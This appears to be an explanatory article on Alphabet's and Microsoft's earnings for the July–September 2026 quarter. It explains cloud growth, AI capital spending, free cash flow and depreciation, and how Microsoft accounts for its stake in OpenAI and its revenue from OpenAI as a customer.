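# The October 2026 earnings reports of Alphabet and Microsoft: cloud growth, AI spending and $10 billion from OpenAI

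## The companies and the accounting terms

On 28 October 2026 Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, published their results for July to September. Alphabet's revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, and revenue at Google Cloud, its computing-rental division, doubled to $30.7 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, $9.1 billion more than the cash its ordinary business brought in, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Microsoft's revenue rose 19% to $92.3 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Revenue at Azure, its cloud platform, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, and its capital spending was $45.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Later that day Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft's quarterly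 filing showed $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is about 27% owned by Microsoft. This revenue came from OpenAI as a customer and is separate from the gain on Microsoft's stake, which added only $207 million to Microsoft's net income.

July through September 2026 is Alphabet's third quarter. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so Microsoft calls the same months the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

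Alphabet's operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Its net income, the profit left after taxes and investment gains or losses, fell 24% to $26.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). (Some reports give $26.2 billion, the part that belongs to common stockholders.) The business also brought in less cash than Alphabet spent on equipment. These figures are all correct but measure different things, and the terms below mostly serve to distinguish them.

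### What a cloud business sells

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure rent out computers. Customers such as banks and online shops run their software and keep their data in Google's or Microsoft's data centers, and pay for what they use instead of buying their own machines. "Microsoft Cloud", which took in $63.9 billion in the quarter, includes Azure, the business version of Microsoft 365 (a subscription to Word, Excel and other programs), part of LinkedIn, and the Dynamics business software. Azure is the closer match for Google Cloud, though Google's figure also includes office software.

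AI has changed what customers rent. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), attributed his cloud division's growth to demand for "AI infrastructure and AI solutions". Infrastructure is, roughly, raw computing power for customers who build or run AI models themselves, while solutions are finished models and the tools around them.

Training and running AI models both take a lot of hardware. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes some chip time. A software company can sell another copy of a spreadsheet program at almost no cost, but a cloud company needs chips to serve another AI customer. It must have a building with power and cooling, and then install the chips, before it can bill that customer.

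In the notes to its accounts for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft put the original cost of its servers, network equipment and software at $190.9 billion, up from $132.8 billion nine months earlier. It had also signed $196.6 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun, so it could not yet earn anything from those buildings.

### Cash and profit

*Operating cash flow* is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in during a period, before it buys any long-lived assets. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is the money it spends on those assets, such as data centers, chips and servers. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus cash capex. A company can use it to pay dividends, buy back its own shares, repay debt or add to its savings. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative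 in the third quarter, with capex at 121% of operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

Cash capex excludes finance leases, which some companies include in their capex totals. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. The company records the asset at once but pays for it over many years. Microsoft took on $19.5 billion of assets this way in the nine months to March 2026. Two companies' capex figures may therefore not be comparable, and subtracting a total that includes leases from operating cash flow gives the wrong free cash flow.

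*Depreciation* is the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against profit each year of the asset's useful life. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last five years. It spends $60 billion in cash now but subtracts only $12 billion a year from profit. Suppose also that the servers bring in $20 billion a year from customers after electricity and other running costs, ignoring taxes and interest.

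| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Capital expenditure | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Free cash flow** | −40 | 20 | 40 |
| Depreciation | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| **Profit** | 8 | 8 | 40 |

Over the five years, profit and free cash flow come to the same $40 billion. In the first year they are $48 billion apart.

If the company buys another $60 billion of servers every year on the same terms, its profit rises from $8 billion to $16 billion to $24 billion, while its free cash flow goes from −$40 billion to −$20 billion to zero. If each year's purchase is bigger than the last, free cash flow can stay negative for much longer, even as profit rises. So negative free cash flow doesn't show whether the spending was wise, which depends on whether the $20 billion a year keeps coming in.

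The profit also depends on the servers' five-year life, which is a guess. If better chips make the servers worthless after three years, the annual charge should have been $20 billion, and the company did not make the $8 billion profit. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the quarter to December 2025, lists the useful lives of its assets among the estimates its managers have to make.

Depreciation also continues long after the purchase, so a spending boom lowers profits for years. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts after the first quarter of 2026 that the company's investment would keep putting pressure on profits through data center running costs, such as energy, and higher depreciation, as Durán reported in *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. Microsoft's quarterly depreciation charge rose from $5.8 billion to $9.0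 billion in the year to March 2026.

The same Microsoft filing, for the quarter ending in December 2025, shows how much profit and cash can differ. Net income was $38.5 billion. To calculate operating cash flow, Microsoft added back $9.2 billion of depreciation and similar charges, which used no cash when it booked them, and subtracted $9.9 billion of gains on investments and derivatives, which brought in no cash from the business. After further adjustments for taxes, pay in shares and the timing of bills, operating cash flow was $35.8 billion. Microsoft also spent $29.9 billion in cash on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $5.9 billion, less than a sixth of net income.

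### Customer payments and stakes

A firm accounts for another company differently depending on whether that company is a customer, a business in which the firm has a large and influential holding, or an investment whose share price rises and falls.

*Revenue* is what customers pay or owe a company for things it has delivered. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power and model development costs, and also pays a revenue share, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. The revenue share is the part of OpenAI's own sales that it gives Microsoft under their contract. Microsoft books it as revenue, together with the fees for Azure, even though it resembles an investor's cut.

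Profit is revenue minus costs, and Microsoft's costs include power, staff and depreciation for the machines that OpenAI uses. Microsoft can also record revenue before it receives the cash. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026, as CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* reports from Microsoft's annual report.

A large holding usually falls under the *equity method*, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company without controlling it. In practice this often means owning between 20% and 50%. The investor books its share of the company's profit or loss as its own, even if no cash moves. In the quarter to September 2025, this treatment of OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. The press used Microsoft's accounts to estimate OpenAI's total loss, which Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures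 OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* put at $11.5 billion.

Estimates of that kind are rough because Microsoft uses a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value instead of multiplying OpenAI's result by 27%. It does this because its rights if OpenAI closed down differ from its percentage holding. As Microsoft explained in the filing for the following quarter, it calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed all its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) at the values in OpenAI's books, and records the change in that amount as income or loss.

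An investor generally revalues ordinary shareholdings to *market value* each quarter if the shares have a ready market price, and the rise or fall goes straight into net income. Shares without a ready market price can stay at cost until a visible transaction, such as a new funding round, sets a new price.

This last treatment largely explains why Alphabet's net income fell even though its operating income rose. Xinhua reports that Alphabet had a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. That swing of $19.4 billion before tax was about twice the rise in operating income. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, traced the loss to Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". That is a fair description as far as Google's own business is concerned, but it slightly understates the effect on Alphabet's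 wealth, since Alphabet could in principle sell the shares and would now get less for them.

The $10 billion was OpenAI's payment for computing, though it is often mistaken for a return on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. A return on the stake would be a dividend, a profit on selling shares, or a paper gain on shares Microsoft still holds. Microsoft could sell all its shares and still be owed for the computing, and it would keep the shares if OpenAI moved all its computing elsewhere. Microsoft records customer payments as revenue, at the top of its income statement, and the result of the stake below operating income, in a line called "other income (expense), net".

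OpenAI's payments to Microsoft raise Microsoft's revenue, but OpenAI records them as costs. They therefore worsen the OpenAI result that Microsoft uses to calculate the value of its claim.

### Dilution gains

A stake can also produce a large profit without any action by the investor. If the company issues new shares at a high enough price, the investor's smaller share of the net assets is worth more than its old, larger share. The investor books the increase as a paper gain, called a *dilution gain*.

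In a hypothetical example, an investor holds 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, so its share is $3 billion. New investors then pay the company $40 billion for a 10% stake. The first investor's stake falls to 27%, which is 30% of the remaining 90%. But the company's net assets rise to $50 billion, so the first investor's share is now $13.5 billion. It books a gain of $10.5 billion but receives no cash, because all $40 billion went to the company.

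The gain comes from the newcomers' payment. They put in $40 billion and got a claim on $5 billion, a tenth of the company's $50 billion in net assets. The other $35 billion of book value went to the existing owners, and the investor's 30% share of that is $10.5 billion. The newcomers were presumably paying for future profits, which net assets don't include. If they had paid less per share than book value, the investor would have booked a loss.

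Microsoft recorded a dilution gain after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Investments in OpenAI added $5.9 billion to Microsoft's other income over the nine months to March 2026, which Microsoft attributes mainly to that gain.

### Backlog

*Backlog*, formally called remaining performance obligation, is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion in the October report, up 73% from a year earlier.

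A company may not yet have billed or collected most of its backlog. Microsoft's backlog was $633 billion at the end of March 2026, but only $53.7 billion of that was unearned revenue, which a company has already billed or collected in advance. Microsoft expected to invoice the rest later, as it delivered the service, and to turn just a quarter of the commercial part into revenue within twelve months. Microsoft says the estimate takes "significant judgments", including whether customers will renegotiate. The value of a backlog therefore depends on whether customers honor their contracts, and the figure leaves out what the company must spend to deliver the service.

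Microsoft's leases can also outlast its commercial contracts, which had an average of about two and a half years left. The data center leases it had signed but not yet begun had terms of up to 21 years, and Microsoft would still owe the rent if customers did not renew.

### GAAP and non-GAAP profit

*GAAP* profit is profit calculated under generally accepted accounting principles, the accounting rules for US companies. *Non-GAAP* profit excludes items that the company chooses, usually because it thinks they hide how the business is doing.

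Microsoft's non-GAAP profit excludes the effect of its investments in OpenAI. For the September 2026 quarter, excluding a $207 million gain barely changed profit, which was $36.6 billion under GAAP and $36.4 billion without the gain. The effect on growth was larger because the year-earlier GAAP figure included the $3.1 billion OpenAI loss. Profit rose 32% under GAAP and 18% on a non-GAAP basis. For the December 2025 quarter, excluding a $7.6 billion OpenAI gain lowered net income from $38.5 billion to $30.9 billion.

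The non-GAAP adjustment removes only the effect of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Both GAAP and non-GAAP results include OpenAI's payments as a customer and any profit Microsoft makes on them, so non-GAAP profit does not show how Microsoft would do without OpenAI.

Microsoft's adjusted earnings exclude some AI investments but not all. For the quarter to June 2026, it announced earnings of $4.81 a share. According to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), that figure excluded a 7-cent loss on OpenAI but included 33 cents from a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models. Without either stake, earnings were $4.48 a share.

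## Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to July 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. This began an exclusive partnership that ended in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). During the partnership, Microsoft raised its total commitment to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025. It then paid only about $100 million a quarter, bringing the total to $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its annual report for the fiscal year ending that month (Microsoft, 2026).

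### The terms before October 2025

Microsoft's investment gave it a claim on OpenAI's future profits and exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, so it could build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Copilot assistants. Azure also had exclusivity on OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and get answers back. A bank that wanted to build on OpenAI's models inside its existing cloud account needed that account to be with Microsoft. When OpenAI wanted more computing, Microsoft had a *right of first refusal*, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another supplier.

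Besides paying for computing, OpenAI gave Microsoft a 20% share of its revenue, according to a CNBC report that Claw Times cites. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a revenue share until April 2026. Microsoft could make money from OpenAI even while OpenAI was losing money. When OpenAI's sales rose, Microsoft received larger revenue-share payments and could bill for more computing. As long as OpenAI could pay its bills, its losses affected Microsoft only through Microsoft's stake in the company.

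For years Microsoft published very little about its investment in OpenAI. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 included a $4.7 billion expense labeled "other, net" without itemizing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. A year later Microsoft put its fiscal 2025 loss from OpenAI at $4.8 billion before tax, so OpenAI accounted for essentially all of that expense. Microsoft first disclosed its percentage stake in October 2025, according to Deep Quarry, when it also first separated the money it had promised OpenAI from the money it had paid.

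### The October 2025 agreement

That disclosure came with a new contract and a reorganization of OpenAI's ownership, which the companies call the recapitalization. OpenAI formed OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's investment in it was worth approximately $135 billion and represented a stake of about 27%, according to OpenAI (2025), which announced the terms on 28 October. These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The percentage is "as-converted", meaning that it counts every claim that can be converted into shares as if it already had been. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5%.

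On Microsoft's quarterly call with analysts the next day, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "we have roughly 10Xed our investment" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's stake, valued at $135 billion, was a little over ten times the $13 billion it had committed. But Microsoft had not sold any of the stake, and most of the increase in value has never appeared in its accounts, for reasons explained below.

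The agreement also changed how OpenAI buys computing. OpenAI contracted to purchase another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it step in ahead of other suppliers. How good a trade this was for Microsoft depends on whether OpenAI can pay for what it ordered.

The order greatly increased Microsoft's commercial backlog, which stood at $392 billion at the end of September 2025, before the $250 billion order was included. By June 2026 the backlog was $678 billion, up 84% in a year, but excluding OpenAI the increase was 25%, as Microsoft (2026) told analysts in July.

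Several of Microsoft's other rights depended on whether OpenAI achieved *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Azure's exclusivity on the API and the revenue share would both last until AGI, although OpenAI would make the revenue share payments over a longer period. People define AGI in very different ways, and both companies had a lot of money at stake, so the agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

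Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft would have no rights to any consumer hardware OpenAI might make.

In return for these longer rights, OpenAI could develop products jointly with other companies and run everything except its API products on any cloud. It could also sell API access to US national security customers whichever cloud they used, and release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

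### How the stake affected Microsoft's profit

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had steadily reduced its profit until the recapitalization produced a large one-off gain. Microsoft's pre-tax losses on OpenAI were $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025. The table shows the next four quarters. The pre-tax figures for the first and last quarters were calculated by subtraction, using Microsoft's half-year, nine-month and full-year totals.

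| $ billion | OpenAI effect before tax | OpenAI effect after tax | Microsoft's net income | Net income without the OpenAI effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | −4.1 | −3.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| October–December 2025 | +10.0 | +7.6 | 38.5 | 30.9 |
| January–March 2026 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| April–June 2026 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **+6.5** | **+5.0** | **133.7** | **128.8** |

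Microsoft's reported net income rose by $10.7 billion between the first and second quarters, then fell by $6.7 billion in the third. Excluding the effect of its OpenAI stake, net income barely changed between the first two quarters and rose by less than $1 billion in the third.

#### July to September 2025: a $3.1 billion loss

The exact loss was $3,086 million after tax, nearly six times the $523 million of a year earlier, according to the figures Microsoft released that October. Its size led Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, to ask on the earnings call whether the $4.1 billion before tax was only Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses or whether the accounting had changed. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the increase was "all due to our percentage of losses" and that the new agreement had not affected the quarter, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost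 $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

Windows Central reported an estimate of $11.5 billion for OpenAI's own loss, which equals $3.1 billion divided by 27%. Thurrott put the loss at about $12 billion, and heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put it at up to $12.1 billion.

The $11.5 billion estimate is probably too low, because it is based on Microsoft's loss after tax. Booking a loss lowers Microsoft's tax bill, but that saving doesn't reduce OpenAI's loss. Using Microsoft's pre-tax loss of $4.1 billion instead gives about $15 billion with a 27% stake and about $12.6 billion with a 32.5% stake. It isn't clear which percentage applies, because the quarter ended four weeks before the recapitalization.

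Even these figures are approximate, because Microsoft's hypothetical-liquidation method doesn't apply a fixed percentage. Microsoft's accounting policy also allows it to record the results of such investments up to three months late, so some of the loss may belong to an earlier quarter. It seems safe to conclude that OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter by this measure, but the figures don't support a much more precise estimate.

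#### October to December 2025: a $7.6 billion gain

In its January 2026 filing, Microsoft reported $10.0 billion of net gains from OpenAI before tax, mostly the dilution gain from the recapitalization. The gain after tax was $7.583 billion, or $1.02 a share, according to the earnings release published the same day (Microsoft, 2026). The $2.4 billion difference is tax, at least part of it deferred tax, which a company charges against profit now but expects to pay later. In its next accounts, Microsoft gave deferred tax on the dilution gain as one reason its tax rate had risen.

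So the pre-tax gain was about $10 billion. This was a paper gain, unrelated to the roughly $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI as a customer that Microsoft disclosed in October 2026.

The $10.0 billion is also a net figure. OpenAI very likely lost money in those three months. If it did, Microsoft's share of the loss is already subtracted from the total, and the dilution gain alone was more than $10.0 billion.

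Microsoft's release reported that net income rose 60% from a year earlier under GAAP, but 23% without the effect of OpenAI. The 60% figure greatly overstates how well Microsoft's software and cloud businesses were doing.

The gain was large, but it captured only a small part of what the stake was supposedly worth. At the end of December 2025, Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $11.5 billion. Two months earlier, OpenAI had valued Microsoft's stake alone at $135 billion. The equity method bases the stake's carrying value on OpenAI's net assets, which are mostly the money investors have put in minus its losses, while the $135 billion reflects what people expect OpenAI to earn in future. If OpenAI's value fell by half, that alone would not require Microsoft to book a loss close to $67 billion, because Microsoft has never booked most of the rise in the stake's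 value.

#### January to June 2026: small effects

In the next quarter, OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's earnings fell to almost nothing. Microsoft recorded a net loss from OpenAI of $19 million before tax, compared with $768 million a year earlier. After tax the loss was $14 million, and Microsoft rounded its effect on earnings per share to zero.

The near-zero result doesn't show that OpenAI had nearly broken even, because a large loss and a large funding round in the same quarter could cancel out. OpenAI's losses lower the book value of Microsoft's claim, and money from new investors can raise it. In its annual report, Microsoft mentioned dilution gains from "other funding activity" as well as from the recapitalization, and its stake had slipped from about 27% to about 25% by June 2026. Microsoft did not give the separate amounts, so readers can only guess how much of the near-zero result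 came from new investors' money.

The effect for April to June 2026 was a gain of $480 million after tax, or 7 cents a share, according to the July earnings release from Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's reported earnings of $4.81 a share included this gain, which Axios had mistakenly described as a loss that Microsoft left out. Earnings were $4.74 a share without the gain, and $4.41 without both the gain and the 33 cents that Axios attributed to the Anthropic stake. Axios' version would put the latter figure at $4.48.

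OpenAI added $6.5 billion to Microsoft's pre-tax profit in fiscal 2026, after reducing it by a total of $6.3 billion over the previous two years. The net gain over the three years was about $0.2 billion, even though Nadella said the investment had grown tenfold. Microsoft's income statement is therefore a poor guide to the stake's market value.

### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the companies had amended their October 2025 agreement so that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would remain OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products would appear first on Azure unless Microsoft was unable and unwilling to support them. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive.

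Before this, OpenAI had agreements with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and with Google Cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), but it lacked Microsoft's permission to sell everything there, above all the API. Within days of the change, Amazon said that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model was available on AWS and that GPT-5.5 would follow in the coming weeks, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.

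This removed one of the main reasons to choose Azure over AWS. A business with all its data at Amazon could now use OpenAI's models without moving that data or opening a second account. But Microsoft would still benefit from OpenAI's sales through Amazon, because of the revenue share and the value of its stake.

#### The revenue share

Under the amendment, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, regardless of progress toward AGI, but the payments would end earlier if they reached a new limit on the total.

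Microsoft did not publish the limit. The Information, a technology news site, reported that it is $38 billion, citing a person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) and said in a fuller version of the story that it could not immediately verify the figure.

If the $38 billion cap and the 20% rate are both right, OpenAI will reach the limit after $190 billion of sales. The cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. That estimate implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid Microsoft $135 billion, which at 20% means sales of $675 billion by the end of 2030. If OpenAI grows more slowly than that, the cap will save it less, or nothing if its sales never reach $190 billion.

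Microsoft gave up potentially very large payments if OpenAI became extremely successful. In return it gained certainty, because a panel of experts could no longer end the payments early by deciding that OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the cap on what it owed Microsoft could make it more attractive to investors, according to The Information's report.

The cap also makes Microsoft's future income from OpenAI more dependent on selling it computing. OpenAI could pay at most $38 billion in revenue share, compared with the $250 billion of Azure services it agreed to buy in October 2025. However, each dollar of revenue share brings Microsoft considerably more profit than a dollar of Azure sales, because Microsoft has to build data centers and fill them with chips to earn the $250 billion, while it spends almost nothing to collect the revenue share.

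#### Microsoft's case for the amendment

Nadella defended the new terms on the April earnings call by pointing to the license. Nadella said Microsoft had a leading model "royalty-free", with rights running to 2032, and "we fully plan to exploit it". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, explained that the model was royalty-free because Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a revenue share. When an analyst on the same call asked how AI could be so profitable, Hood said the technology Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "free to us for a long time" and that this helps its profit margins, according to Microsoft's transcript.

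This is partly true, because Microsoft sells tens of millions of Copilot subscriptions and can run OpenAI's models in them without paying a fee for each sale. But "free" is an overstatement, since Microsoft has put $11.9 billion into OpenAI and must still pay for the servers that run the models. The license is also worth less now that Microsoft's rivals can get the same models.

### The first disclosure of revenue from OpenAI

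Microsoft first disclosed how much revenue it earned from OpenAI in its annual report on 29 July 2026. It had already told investors about its stake in the company and about OpenAI's Azure commitments. In fiscal 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share.

Microsoft makes the disclosure, and explains the reason for it, in a note on accounting policies. US accounting rules treat a company in which an investor holds an equity-method stake as a *related party*. They require disclosure of dealings with related parties because such companies might not bargain as independent companies would. Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, so it had to disclose OpenAI's spending as a customer.

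The $24.1 billion was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion and about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. The figure is revenue before any costs, so it does not show how much of that investment Microsoft had earned back. In its annual report, Microsoft did not disclose its profit on the OpenAI business or split the revenue between computing and the revenue share, which have very different costs.

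Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI can explain little of the Azure revenue it received from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. Microsoft invested only about $0.3 billion between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026, so nearly all the money for OpenAI's bills in those nine months must have come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders. The common suspicion that Microsoft's investment came straight back as Azure revenue may be right for some of the earlier years, when Microsoft put in most of its $11.9 billion.

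Microsoft had already given hints of how much revenue it received from OpenAI. In its accounts for the quarter to March 2026, it stated that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, which put OpenAI below $8.3 billion for that quarter. On the July call, Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion of cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models. If all of OpenAI's $24.1 billion was cloud revenue, it made up about 11% of that total and nearly all the cloud revenue that came from frontier model companies.

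At the fiscal 2026 rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend the $250 billion it has committed to Azure, even if the revenue share is counted as computing. The commitment therefore implies that OpenAI's spending on Azure will grow a great deal. It soon rose from an average of $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 to $10 billion in July to September 2026.

At the end of June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of its average payments. Microsoft's usual terms require payment within 30 to 60 days, but all its customers together owed it $80.9 billion on the same date, which was also about three months of revenue. By this measure OpenAI was no slower to pay than Microsoft's customers in general. If OpenAI's purchases were rising during the year, as seems likely, the $6.0 billion covered less than three months at the latest rate.

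## Alphabet's cloud sales and spending up to July 2026

While Microsoft and OpenAI were rewriting their contract, Google Cloud's annual growth rate rose from 34% to 82%, and Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to below zero. The table covers the four quarters before the October report, using figures from Alphabet's earnings releases, filings and analyst calls. The operating margin is Google Cloud's operating income as a percentage of its revenue.

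| $ billion | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Cloud operating margin | Cloud backlog at end of quarter | Alphabet's capex | Alphabet's free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 15.2 | 34% | 23.7% | 155 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 17.7 | 48% | 30.1% | 240 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 32.9% | 462 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 35.6% | 514 | 44.9 | −5.9 |

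Backlog grew fastest of all, though a change in counting somewhat inflated the jump shown in the table for early 2026. In that quarter Alphabet began to include contracts of a year or less, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June. The new total also included orders for Google's own AI chips, but Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said that ordinary cloud contracts still made up the majority.

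Alphabet expected to turn just over half of its backlog into revenue within two years. That averages more than $32 billion a quarter, compared with Google Cloud's revenue of $24.8 billion from April to June. Google had already signed contracts for much of its future growth, and it needed more machines to fulfill them.

### Demand and the shortage of capacity

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said that AI solutions, such as access to Google's Gemini models, contributed most to cloud growth in early 2026, and that AI infrastructure also grew strongly. Pichai said that revenue from products built on Google's generative models had risen nearly 800% in a year. He gave no dollar amount to show how large the business is, and the percentage may be high mainly because revenue started low.

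Customers who connect their own software to Google's models were processing 10 billion tokens a minute in late 2025, 16 billion by April 2026 and about 22 billion by July. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. In the first quarter, existing customers used 45% more than they had signed up for, and in the second quarter they exceeded it by more than 50%.

In April Pichai said that cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand", and in July he said that supply was still short. When an analyst asked how Google allocates its limited computing capacity, Pichai replied that it starts with what its research lab, Google DeepMind, needs to train new models, then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. Cloud customers therefore compete with Google's own products for chips, and the growth rates in the table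 depend partly on how many chips Google allocated to those customers.

Google also began to rent computers from other companies. Ashkenazi warned in July that this would reduce profitability (Jander, 2026, *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells*). In June Alphabet signed a short-term lease that committed it to pay about $5.8 billion, starting in the third quarter. It had also signed $85.2 billion of other leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with some lasting as long as 26 years.

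Google Cloud's margin rose despite the shortage. Its second-quarter operating income more than tripled in a year, from $2.8 billion to $8.8 billion, an increase equal to more than half of its $11.1 billion in additional revenue. In April, Ashkenazi attributed the rising margin mainly to fast revenue growth and efficient operations.

Alphabet's accounting also raises Google Cloud's reported profit. Alphabet doesn't charge the division for certain shared research, including work on its general AI models. Those costs fall under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter. Depreciation reduces profit only once equipment is ready for use, and at the end of June Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier.

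### Selling TPUs

Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), which it uses for Gemini and rents to cloud customers. In April 2026 Pichai announced that Google would also deliver TPUs to a small group of customers for use in their own data centers.

Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how Google would price the chips, given the high return it could earn by using them for multi-year cloud contracts instead. Pichai answered that some customers, including financial firms with very demanding AI workloads and some leading AI labs, wanted the hardware on their own premises. Larger volumes also bring economies of scale, which help Google invest in the next generation of chips.

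Google sells computers even though it is short of them, probably because chips are only part of the shortage. A buyer with its own data center supplies the building and the power, while Google's own data centers generally take several years to build.

TPU sales make Google Cloud's revenue harder to interpret. Google records rental revenue as customers use the machines, but it generally records the price of hardware it sells when the customer takes control of it. A large delivery can therefore raise revenue in one quarter and make the next look weak by comparison. Google recorded its first revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expected most of the rest in 2027. Alphabet attributed that quarter's growth mainly to its ordinary cloud platform.

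Alphabet treats TPU systems that it intends to sell as inventory, not capex, so the cost of building them reduces operating cash flow before they are sold. Its inventory, which also includes Pixel phones, rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Without that increase, free cash flow for the half-year would have been about $12 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

### The 2026 spending forecast

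On 4 February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. Fortune (2026) reported that it had spent $91.4 billion in 2025 and $52.5 billion in 2024. Analysts had expected about $115 billion to $120 billion for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Management attributed the planned spending to customer demand and the opportunities it saw in AI.

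Alphabet raised the range to $180–190 billion in April because of an acquisition rather than new cloud orders. Ashkenazi said the forecast now included investment related to Intersect, a renewable energy developer that Alphabet had bought in March for $5.9 billion to help it add power and data centers faster.

The July increase was larger and had more to do with AI demand. Alphabet now expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 because it was speeding up the delivery of new capacity, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026). About 60% of its second-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Google Raises 2026 CapEx to $205B as AI Demand Outpaces Capacity*.

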